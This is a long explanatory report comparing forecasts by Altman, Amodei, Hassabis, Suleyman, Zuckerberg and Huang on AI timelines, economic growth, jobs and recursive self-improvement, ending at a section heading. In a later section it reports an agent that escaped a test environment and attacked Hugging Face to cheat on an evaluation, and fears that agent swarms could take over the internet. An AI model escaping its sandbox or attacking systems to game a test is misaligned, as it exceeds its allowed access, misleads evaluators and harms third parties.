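# How disruptive will the AI transition be? The diverging forecasts of Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Suleyman, Zuckerberg and Huang

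## Six executives and the parts of a disruption forecast

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from assisting people to doing most cognitive work, together with the social change that follows. Nobody knows how disruptive it will be. Economists publish estimates, but the forecasts that make headlines tend to come from a few executives whose companies build the technology, and they disagree. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that about a month later Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told startup founders that every job will change and that employment will grow. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei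 of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have also made forecasts, and some of them have changed their message during 2026.

Disruption here means the size and speed of the losses and adjustments that the transition imposes on workers, firms and institutions. This differs from the size of the change itself. A technology could make a country several times richer over fifty years with fairly little disruption, while a smaller change that happens in three years could ruin many people. So Hassabis and Huang do not strictly contradict each other, even though they sound far apart.

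### Who the six are

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. He still held the post on 1 December 2026, when he spoke at re:Invent, Amazon's annual cloud conference, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with OpenAI's. The Russian news outlet ПРАЙМ still identified him as chief executive, and Suleyman as Microsoft's head of AI, in its 1 December report *Глава Microsoft призвал прекратить разработку систем ИИ* (2026).

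Hassabis is the only one of the six whose job has changed. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014, and led Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, until August 2026. He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and still runs the drug-discovery firm Isomorphic Labs, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, now leads the unit. Hassabis made his Industrial Revolution comparison while he was still chief executive. He is still part of the debate, as Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the new role would let him focus fully on shaping the future of human-level AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *'With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum'*.

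Suleyman is chief executive of Microsoft AI, and *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) still gave him that title in late November. Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and tools that help companies manage AI agents (programs that carry out many steps of work on their own). It offers its own models alongside OpenAI's (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Co-Pilot Workspaces To Agent 365 Business Analytics*). Jacob Andreou runs Copilot, although older articles put Suleyman in charge of it. *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft's AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026) profiled Andreou in June.

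Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and special voting shares give him effective control of the company. His essay on Meta's website, *The Future is for Everyone*, describes the company's main AI project as "personal superintelligence", an agent for each user that works around the clock on that person's health, career, finances and hobbies. He writes that most rival labs build for companies and governments instead.

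Huang differs from the other five because his company, Nvidia, mainly supplies the chips on which they build. OpenAI uses Nvidia's hardware in its data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *'Mistake Corrected'* (2026). Google is a partial exception because it also invests in its own custom AI chips. Nvidia has put billions of dollars into AI startups that then buy its chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026).

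According to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), Huang stepped down as CEO on 12 November 2026 under pressure over his private life, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, stood in for him until the board reinstated him on 23 November. In NVIDIA's statement that day, Huang said he was returning "at the beginning of a new industrial revolution". Hassabis uses the same comparison, though the two men evidently expect very different decades.

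### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but the six executives do not all set the same bar. Hassabis uses the term for a "really general" intelligence. Suleyman talks about human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks", which is a lower bar because it leaves out the thinking people do outside paid work. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is a higher bar because it requires genius-level ability on the scale of a whole population. A reader who compares the three men's dates without checking their definitions will see some false disagreements and miss some real ones.

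Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best people at most cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes months and a slow one takes many years. The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the new AI is then better at that research.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from first availability to ordinary use across the economy. Much of the disagreement about jobs depends on the difference between what AI can do and what people actually use it for.

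### Five questions inside one

"How disruptive will AI be?" is not a single question, and it has no natural unit. Anyone who answers it has answered five others along the way, often without saying so:

1. When does human-level AI arrive?
2. How fast does AI improve after that?
3. How long do firms take to put it to use?
4. Does it lower or raise the demand for workers?
5. How well do institutions adjust?

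Readers can't tell much about how disruptive the AI transition will be from the arrival date alone. The date still gets a lot of the attention, probably because it is the easiest part of a forecast to quantify. Hassabis, for example, puts AGI at about 2030, give or take a year.

AI might stay near human level for a decade, giving people time to adapt, or it might pass that level within a few months. There are signs of the second possibility. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. In the same month, Suleyman called AI improving AI a dangerous capability. Helping still falls short of AI developing its successors on its own, and Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep people overseeing the process. If AI did develop its successors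 on its own, a company that spent a year learning to use one generation of AI would find it obsolete by the end of that year.

A forecast also depends on diffusion, or how quickly organisations put AI to use. Once a model can do an insurance adjuster's work, an insurer still has to connect it to company records, find out how often it gets claims wrong, settle who pays for the mistakes, and reorganise the office. Someone who expects very capable AI very soon can therefore still expect offices to look familiar for a while. Amodei holds roughly this view. He thinks AI could beat people in many areas within one or two years while the labour market adapts with a delay, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*.

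The six disagree even about whether AI will raise or lower the demand for workers. A job is a bundle of tasks, and when AI takes over some of them, an employer can cut staff, or keep the staff and produce more. Economists call it augmentation when AI raises a worker's output without replacing the worker. Augmentation doesn't guarantee that employment holds up, because if each worker produces twice as much, customers have to buy the extra output. Whether they do depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If AI makes a service cheaper, the number of people providing it may grow if customers buy much more of it, but will fall if customers already have all they want.

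The last question concerns governments, schools, courts and welfare systems, about which several of the six have quite specific hopes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries most about speed. He argues that AI can go from a toy to the full country of geniuses in the several years that the US Congress can take to act. He proposes wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If the demand for labour falls permanently, he would move to long-term income support, which the state could fund by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. He also worries about the institutions that deal with AI's benefits. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to produce far more candidates than regulators can handle.

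Zuckerberg relies less on the state to get workers through the change. He hopes a personal agent that teaches very well will help people learn new skills, so that wide access to the technology helps workers make much of the adjustment. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the economists he meets are pretty skeptical, and that they ought to start planning now for a world that may need a new type of economic system. Each of these views is compatible with almost any date for AGI, and none has been tested at the scale the three men have in mind.

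Institutions can also change the earlier answers. Amodei wants the US government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Altman wrote on 30 November 2026 that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Suleyman told Axios that developers who cannot control their systems should stop building them, and ПРАЙМ carried his remarks the next day. If companies or governments acted on any of these proposals, takeoff could slow down, which would give everyone further along the chain more time.

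The later questions can decide whether a forecast shows job losses or job growth, even when people agree on when AGI will arrive. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anna and Ben both expect human-level AI in 2030 and are forecasting jobs in a country with 100,000 bookkeepers, where the law requires a person to check and sign every set of accounts. With AI, each bookkeeper can serve twice as many clients at half the fee. Anna thinks that every firm will switch within two years and that the lower fee will bring in only 10 per cent more work, so the number of bookkeepers will fall to 55,000 in 2032. Ben thinks that the switch will take twenty years and that small traders who never kept proper books will start paying for them. He expects the work to grow to two and a half times its old volume, which would raise the number of bookkeepers to 125,000 in 2050.

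Speed alone would make a large difference. Suppose Anna is right about demand and Ben is right about the twenty years. Then 45,000 jobs disappear, or 2,250 a year. If bookkeepers work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread, about 2,500 of them retire every year, so employers could shrink the profession without dismissing anyone. But they would hire almost nobody, so newly qualified bookkeepers would struggle to find work.

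### The six positions in brief

The six executives' best-known statements mostly answer different questions from the list, so ranking them from calm to alarmed would not be enough to compare them. Hassabis's comparison is about size and speed. Huang's and Zuckerberg's forecasts are about the demand for workers. Suleyman's is about which tasks AI will be able to take over, but people heard it as a forecast about jobs. Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* that by June Suleyman was saying AI would automate mundane tasks in the next 18 months but would not replace white-collar jobs.

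Dates matter for the same reason. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei and Altman have both softened their earlier warnings about employment. Altman said in May 2026 that he did not expect a global "jobs apocalypse". Amodei's and Zuckerberg's essays are undated, but both refer to events of 2026, and Zuckerberg describes the July security incident at the AI company Hugging Face as having happened in recent weeks.

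| Executive | Position | Date | Venue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A "new renaissance"; what people expect of AI "totally changed" by the end of 2027 | 1 December 2026 | AWS re:Invent conference | Business Standard |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Powerful AI likely if current trends hold for a year or two longer; job losses possibly large and lasting | 2026 | Essay on his own website | Amodei |
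| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind and Alphabet | Ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster | Published 18 June 2026 | Stanford Graduate School of Business | McDowell |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Most white-collar tasks fully automated within 12 to 18 months | Before June 2026 | Financial Times interview | The Decoder |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence for everyone, and more employment over time | Second half of 2026 | Essay on Meta's website | Meta |
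| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Tasks automated, every job changed, more jobs overall | 25–26 July 2026 | Y Combinator's Startup School, San Francisco | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

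## How large a change each predicts, and over how many years

Hassabis has made the best-known claim about the size of the transition. In August 2025 he told The Guardian that the change would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution "and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Will Be ‘10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*. On the 20VC podcast he dropped the "maybe" and described AGI's effects as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. In the Stanford conversation he said people will realise in ten years that they are now "in the foothills of the singularity", Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes too fast for people to follow or predict.

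Hassabis has also given a longer timetable. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he expected a "renaissance" on a 15-year timeline, and that the next decade might be a period of shakeout and adaptation.

"Ten times the Industrial Revolution" has no unit. Hassabis could mean income, life expectancy, the pace of science or something broader. The arithmetic below uses income because it is the easiest to work with, but someone who thinks AI will mainly cure diseases could accept Hassabis's formula and still reject all the numbers that follow.

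### Ten Industrial Revolutions in figures

Estimates of how much incomes rose during the Industrial Revolution depend on the country and the dates a historian picks. If, for illustration, income per person rose by 70 per cent over a century, "ten times" that could mean two different things.

Hassabis could mean ten times the gain in income. That would be a gain of 700 per cent instead of 70 per cent, which would leave income at eight times its starting level. To get there in ten years, income would have to grow by about 23 per cent a year.

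Or he could mean ten times the compound growth. Economists usually compare growth over long periods on a logarithmic scale, where a rise of 70 per cent counts the same whether a country starts poor or rich. On that scale, ten times as much growth means ten successive rises of 70 per cent, which would multiply income by about 200. For that to happen in a decade, income would have to rise by 70 per cent every year.

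Someone who earns £30,000 today would earn £240,000 after ten years if Hassabis means ten times the gain, and about £6 million if he means ten times the compound growth. The historical starting figure matters too, though much more for one interpretation than for the other:

| Assumed rise in income over the Industrial Revolution | Ten times the gain, within a decade | Ten times the compound growth, within a decade |
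|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 6-fold (20 per cent a year) | 58-fold (50 per cent a year) |
| 70 per cent | 8-fold (23 per cent a year) | 202-fold (70 per cent a year) |
| 100 per cent | 11-fold (27 per cent a year) | 1,024-fold (100 per cent a year) |

The smaller version is probably closer to what Hassabis has in mind. Houses, railways and power stations take years to build however clever their designers are, and it is hard to see how a whole population could become 200 times richer before most of these structures had been replaced. The smaller version is also less sensitive to uncertainty about the past, as it stays between 20 and 27 per cent a year across the whole table.

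Hassabis's phrase "decade instead of a century" implies that "ten times faster" means in a tenth of the time. If it meant ten times the yearly pace, a change ten times the size would still take a century. Fitting that change into a decade means the yearly pace must rise by far more than a factor of ten. A 70 per cent rise over a century is about 0.5 per cent a year, so growth of 23 per cent a year is more than forty times as fast.

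The extra five years in Fortune's account would make the required annual growth much lower. An eightfold rise over fifteen years needs growth of about 15 per cent a year, which is in the middle of the range Amodei has given.

### Amodei's 10 to 20 per cent a year

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats an earlier suggestion that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, may be able to grow by a sustained 10–20 per cent a year. After ten years, an economy would be 2.6 times its original size at 10 per cent annual growth and 6.2 times at 20 per cent.

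Nothing like this has happened in modern America. US GDP has grown by about 3 per cent a year on average since 1947, and productivity by about 2 per cent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. At 3 per cent a year, an economy grows by about a third in a decade.

Amodei only claims that such growth "may be possible", and reports of his number vary. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* gives it as 10–15 per cent a year, which would at most quadruple the economy in a decade. Others in the field have suggested much faster growth. OODA Loop also cites the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30 per cent a year and beyond, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Amodei's company, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop takes that to mean doubling every year, which would make the economy about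 a thousand times larger in a decade.

In the same essay he says we will likely get a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. This is slightly bolder than his growth range. A century of productivity growth at 2 per cent a year multiplies output per worker by about seven, and achieving that in ten years would take growth of 22 per cent a year. Fitting a century of total US growth at 3 per cent a year into the same ten years would take 34 per cent a year.

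This sevenfold rise is close to the eightfold rise in the smaller version of Hassabis's formula, so the two men may well expect about the same amount of change. The results are similar because Hassabis multiplies eighteenth-century growth by ten, while the other forecast starts from modern growth, which is much faster.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines whether any economy could grow this fast. Davidson notes that the growth of world output has sped up a great deal over the last 10,000 years. Growth theory explains this as a loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. The loop broke when people in richer countries started having fewer children, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for the past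 150 years. AI that can do workers' jobs might restart the loop, because the economy could spend its extra output on building more AI workers. Davidson calls growth in world output "explosive" above 30 per cent a year, a threshold higher than anything in Amodei's range.

Simulations by RAND, an American research organisation, produced lower estimates. RAND compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it is fully autonomous and can completely replace workers. Across many runs with varied assumptions, GDP grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster in Agent World, with a median of 2.6 points. If Tool World grew at America's usual 3 per cent a year, Agent World would grow at about 7 per cent and nearly double in size over a decade. That rate is still below the bottom of Amodei's range. RAND also treats its results as an upper bound, since Agent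 World assumes that developers make the technology safe and that it works.

### Acemoglu's 1.5 per cent in total

The lowest forecast in the debate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. In October 2026, only months after predicting human-level AI in most professional tasks, Suleyman reposted Acemoglu's estimates on X. They were that AI will replace about 5 per cent of what people do over the next decade and add roughly 1.5 per cent to GDP, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

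The post introduced an essay by Acemoglu in *The Humanist Review*, Microsoft AI's magazine, according to Rediff's *AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade* (2026). Acemoglu had already written nearly the same sentence about 5 per cent in December 2024, in Mint's *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*. So Suleyman has endorsed Acemoglu's forecast, and its reliability depends on how Acemoglu made it.

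Acemoglu starts by estimating that, by the end of the 2020s, AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20 per cent of the work in the US economy, according to Inc. Russia. He excludes harder work because it needs judgement or social skills, and manufacturing and construction because they need better robots.

He then assumes, based on how electricity and computers spread, that firms will automate about a quarter of those tasks within ten years, which reduces the 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

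To get from tasks to the whole economy, Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the paper behind the estimate, it amounts to one multiplication:

**productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks**

Productivity here means total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The published paper puts the gain at 0.66 per cent at most over ten years. With 5 per cent of tasks affected, that implies an average saving of about 13 per cent on each. Out of every £100 that firms spend on production, £5 goes on tasks that AI takes over, and making those tasks 13 per cent cheaper saves 65p.

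Acemoglu suspects that even this is too high. The early studies of AI at work covered tasks that are easy to learn and whose results are easy to check. He expects AI to save less on tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success. Allowing for this lowers the gain to about 0.55 per cent, the figure Lichtenberg (2026) still gave for him in June.

The effect on GDP is larger than the effect on productivity, because firms that become more productive also tend to invest more. Including this investment, Acemoglu estimates that AI will add between 1.1 and 1.6 per cent to GDP over the decade, according to MIT. The 1.5 per cent in Suleyman's post is near the top of that range.

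These figures are easy to misread as yearly rates. The economist Tyler Cowen warned against this in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), when a draft of the paper put the productivity gain at 0.71 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year. Cowen thought a gain of 0.71 percentage points *a year*, ten times as much, was plausible.

Acemoglu's figure is also in addition to ordinary growth, whereas Amodei's is the whole growth rate. To make them comparable, the table adds Acemoglu's 1.5 per cent to the US average. The rows for Hassabis use the illustrative 70 per cent and refer to income per person.

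| Forecast | Growth per year | Size after ten years, as a multiple of today |
|---|---|---|
| US average since 1947 continues | 3 per cent | 1.34 |
| US average plus Acemoglu's effect of AI | 3.15 per cent | 1.36 |
| Amodei, low end | 10 per cent | 2.6 |
| Amodei, high end | 20 per cent | 6.2 |
| Hassabis, ten times the gain | 23 per cent | 8 |
| Hassabis, ten times the compound growth | 70 per cent | About 200 |

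One objection to Acemoglu's inputs is that AI has advanced since he chose them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, and programming is not simple office work. According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu agrees that models have developed faster than he and other experts expected, but he thinks his forecast is broadly holding up because there are still few applications that firms can easily adopt and that change how they produce things.

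Even roughly doubling each of Acemoglu's inputs would close little of the gap. If AI could do 40 per cent of the work, firms automated half of that, and they saved 26 per cent on each task, productivity would rise by about 5 per cent over ten years. That is eight times his estimate, but only half a per cent a year. For cost savings alone to produce even the low end of Amodei's range, AI would have to cut the total cost of everything the economy makes by about 61 per cent.

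The main objection is therefore that the multiplication counts only what firms save when AI does existing tasks more cheaply. It leaves out the gains from an AI that discovers a new material, designs a better robot or improves the next AI, which is where Amodei expects much of the growth to come from. Acemoglu's method is sensible, and his answer is probably right to within a factor of ten, if AI remains a cheaper way of doing paperwork, but the method measures the wrong thing if AI takes over research as well. We can't tell whether it will from the evidence that AI cuts costs in offices.

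Acemoglu's doubts are mostly about full automation. He has used dictation software since 1997 because of problems with his hands. A recent version was billed as 99 per cent accurate, but he still has to reread every email, because the remaining 1 per cent can change what a sentence means. This is a fair point about tasks in which somebody must catch every error, but it applies less well to research, where scientists are used to discarding most of their ideas and one good idea can make up for all the failures.

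### Altman, Zuckerberg and Huang

The other three executives are harder to place in the table. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, dated 10 June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He also wrote that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different", and he expects people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* quotes this passage with some disbelief.

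Altman expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit", but he also thinks that in a few decades the gradual changes "will have amounted to something big", TechRadar reported. He could agree with all of Amodei's growth figures and still call the result gentle. An economy that grows by 20 per cent a year grows by only about 1.5 per cent a month, which most people would struggle to notice, but after ten years it would be about six times as large.

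According to PC Gamer, Altman has written on his blog that within a decade everyone on earth may be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person can today.

The title of his essay also implies that the change will go well. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, took the title to suggest an impact that is "big but manageable and even mundane", and pointed out that Altman is hardly a disinterested observer. Zvi, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, was much harsher in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks Altman is trying to convince people that everything will be fine when by default it clearly will not be. If Zvi is right, slow and steady progress is not reassuring, because people could also lose control of AI gradually.

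Zuckerberg expects historical trends to continue, with more employment over time. If that includes the trend in US growth, the economy would be about a third larger in ten years, much as it would have been without AI. This is hard to reconcile with his promise of superintelligence for everyone. Both could be true if people take a long time to make use of the technology, or use it mainly for things that GDP doesn't count, such as better health or more enjoyable hobbies.

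Huang predicts the direction of change but not its size or speed. He says every job will change and employment will grow, which could happen with economic growth of 2 per cent a year or 20. His phrase "a new industrial revolution" doesn't narrow the range, because he doesn't say how large or fast this one would be compared with the first. A repeat at the original size and pace would be slow by today's standards. The illustrative 70 per cent over a century is about half a per cent a year, a fraction of the US economy's current growth rate. Hassabis also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, but almost all of the disruption in his forecast comes from multiplying both its size and its pace by ten.

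### Power, daily life and purpose

A growth rate doesn't measure how the money is distributed. Hassabis conceded in the Guardian interview that the gains of the Industrial Revolution were hardly shared equally, as PC Gamer noted. Amodei goes further and fears an economy "stuck on the hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

Both could happen together. Suppose an economy produces £100 billion a year and pays £60 billion of it in wages. It grows by 20 per cent a year for ten years, to about £620 billion, while AI takes over so much of the work that the share going to wages falls from 60 per cent to 10. Workers then receive about £62 billion between them, only £2 billion more than before, although the economy produces six times as much.

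The owners of the technology would receive much of the rest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares the present with the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 per cent of US GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk already has roughly $700 billion. Amodei can imagine AI companies and their suppliers together earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. Some personal fortunes would then run well into the trillions.

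Amodei thinks this could damage democracy as well as fairness. Governments have to listen to ordinary citizens partly because the economy cannot run without them. If AI does most of the work, citizens lose that leverage, and a few very rich people could end up controlling policy. Force might also become easier to concentrate. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, who sometimes refuse illegal orders, but a fully automated army of drones might obey such orders. Amodei includes AI companies among the possible culprits because they have the data centres, the expertise and daily contact with millions of users. He admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one.

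None of this would necessarily show up in GDP. A country could keep or lose its democracy whether it grew at 3 per cent a year or 20. Acemoglu's 1.5 per cent is therefore less reassuring than it looks. He would probably agree, since in the Mint article he worries about the mass surveillance and voter manipulation that existing AI makes possible.

Amodei and Altman also differ about how strange daily life will become. Altman is struck by how normal everything feels. Amodei expects a world with billions of minds much smarter than people to be "a very weird world to live in". He gives examples of what might go wrong, without saying how likely they are. People might become addicted to talking to AI, or let it tell them what to do and say at every moment, and end up with good lives but little control over them. An AI might also invent a religion and convert millions. But a century of medical progress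 in a few years could greatly lengthen human life, which might matter more to most people than another doubling of their income.

The two are closer on what people would live for. The families and lakes that Altman mentions are things people can enjoy without being the best in the world at anything. Amodei makes the same argument outright, saying that people can find purpose in stories and projects they love, provided that society stops tying a person's worth to the economic value they produce. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he ranks the problem of purpose above the problem of income, and doubts that policy can address it directly. He is optimistic, but doesn't explain how a society could change the way it values people within a few years. Many people who lose a job today find the loss of purpose hard even when they have enough to live on.

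### Which of these claims could turn out wrong

Altman's statement about the 2030s is nearly impossible to refute. He chose the "most important ways" himself, and they include swimming in lakes, which people will presumably keep doing whatever happens to the economy. He also claims that everyone will outdo today's most impactful person, but he doesn't say how to measure impact, and some kinds of impact aren't open to everyone, since only one person at a time can be president of the United States.

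Huang and Zuckerberg have said which way employment will go, but those statements alone don't show how big a change either man expects, so statisticians can check only the direction.

Acemoglu's estimate is precise, but an extra 0.15 per cent a year would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in GDP growth. Several years of growth at 6 or 7 per cent could show that the estimate is too low, since they would be hard to explain without AI, but growth figures could hardly show that it is right. Acemoglu seems to hold the estimate with little confidence. Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* reports that it was described as "no more than a guesstimate".

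Amodei's range is the easiest to test, because national statistics offices publish growth figures every quarter. He says only that such growth "may be possible", so slower growth would not strictly disprove the forecast. But if rich countries were still growing at 3 per cent after five years of powerful AI, it would have failed in practice.

Hassabis would need to say what he is measuring and when his decade begins. On 20VC he applied the formula to AGI, so the decade seems to begin when AGI arrives. He expects that in about 2030, which would put the end of the decade at about 2040. But growth of 23 per cent a year is so far above recent rates that two or three years of figures should show whether he is roughly right.

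## When human-level AI arrives and whether it then improves itself

Hassabis expects AGI in about 2030, and Amodei expects something more powerful sooner. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer". His country of geniuses would then arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Scaling laws predict how much more capable AI becomes as developers use more computing power, and he says more than a decade of evidence supports them.

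Hassabis thinks current AI still lacks continual learning. A model that makes a mistake on Monday will tend to repeat it on Tuesday unless its developer retrains it or someone adds the correction to its instructions. He also thinks AI needs better memory, better planning over long periods and more consistency. A model may solve a very hard maths problem and then get an easy one wrong.

Amodei's standard is higher than Hassabis's, yet he expects AI to meet it two or three years earlier, so they disagree by more than their dates suggest. Suleyman and Hassabis may disagree by less than theirs suggest, because Suleyman's 12 to 18 months applied only to professional tasks. An AI could perhaps do most of those while still lacking some of what Hassabis requires, so both forecasts could be right.

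Altman doesn't give a date because he thinks the process has already begun. In July 2026, a year after his essay on the gentle singularity, he told the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the term in 2005, meant something more dramatic. He predicted human-level AI in about 2029 and a merger of people and computers in about 2045. Altman's singularity starts while people are still in control and daily life feels normal, so almost any new capability could count as evidence for it.

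Altman spoke days after an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the models were still trying to finish a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. For the singularity, Jackson would also expect an AI to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. That seems a reasonable minimum, since "singularity" used to mean the point after which the future can't be predicted.

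In his August 2026 essay on Meta's website, Zuckerberg wrote that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". This could mean 2028 or 2031, and he doesn't say when AI will first match people. Huang has said little about arrival dates or self-improvement, and he doesn't tie his forecast of more jobs to any date for human-level AI.

| Executive | What arrives | When | AI that improves AI |
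|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | The singularity, gradually | Already under way (July 2026) | "The takeoff has started" (June 2025) |
| Suleyman | Human-level performance on most professional tasks | Within 12 to 18 months (before June 2026) | A dangerous capability |
| Amodei | A country of geniuses in a datacenter | In a year or two, if scaling laws hold (June 2026) | Has begun and is speeding up progress (September 2026) |
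| Zuckerberg | Superintelligence | In the next few years (August 2026) | Labs that refuse to use it will fall behind |
| Hassabis | A "really general" intelligence | About 2030, give or take a year | Supports Amodei's call to slow down (September 2026) |
| Huang | No stated threshold | No date | Little said |

### Amodei's claim that progress has sped up

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. This claim about the present is easier to check than a predicted date. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "everything is happening faster"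 and that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain".

Altman responded to the September essay by saying that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis said the details needed work but the "direction is correct" (Das, 2026, *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down*). So Hassabis takes the speed of progress seriously even though he expects AGI later than Amodei does.

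In his September essay, Amodei called the process recursive self-improvement and said that it "is starting to happen". In June, *When AI builds itself*, a paper from his company, Anthropic, had defined the term more strictly, as an AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and said "We are not there yet". The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant that AI now does part of the work, and in November he did distinguish "full" recursive self-improvement from what is happening now. But a reader who applies Anthropic's definition to his essay will think that he claimed much more.

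### How the feedback loop works

In recursive self-improvement, each model speeds up the research that leads to the next one. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much each improvement speeds up research, compared with how much more research the next improvement takes. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so the existence of such a loop is weak evidence of acceleration.

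Improvements usually get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose while research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes. If AI follows the same pattern, progress will slow unless each new model speeds up research enough to offset the growing difficulty.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this comparison as a multiplication. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates for each model.

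**strength of the loop = return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI response to efficiency**

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. It has roughly tripled every year, and so has research effort, which gives a value of about 1.
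- The research gain per ECI point is how much more productive research becomes when AI improves by one point. Cunningham and colleagues put it at roughly 9 per cent, or 0.09, since the launch of coding agents.
- The ECI response to efficiency is about 6.5. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 of a point, and tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

If the result is above 1, AI progress accelerates even if the lab never adds another researcher or chip, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Below 1, progress slows unless people and chips keep increasing. The group's figures give 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. For the result to reach 1, each ECI point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

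Labs have been tripling their research effort every year and gaining about seven points a year from better algorithms, so effort has had to grow by about 15 per cent for each point to keep progress steady. If AI provides 9 of that 15 per cent, people and chips have to provide the other 6.

### A loop that fades and a loop that takes off

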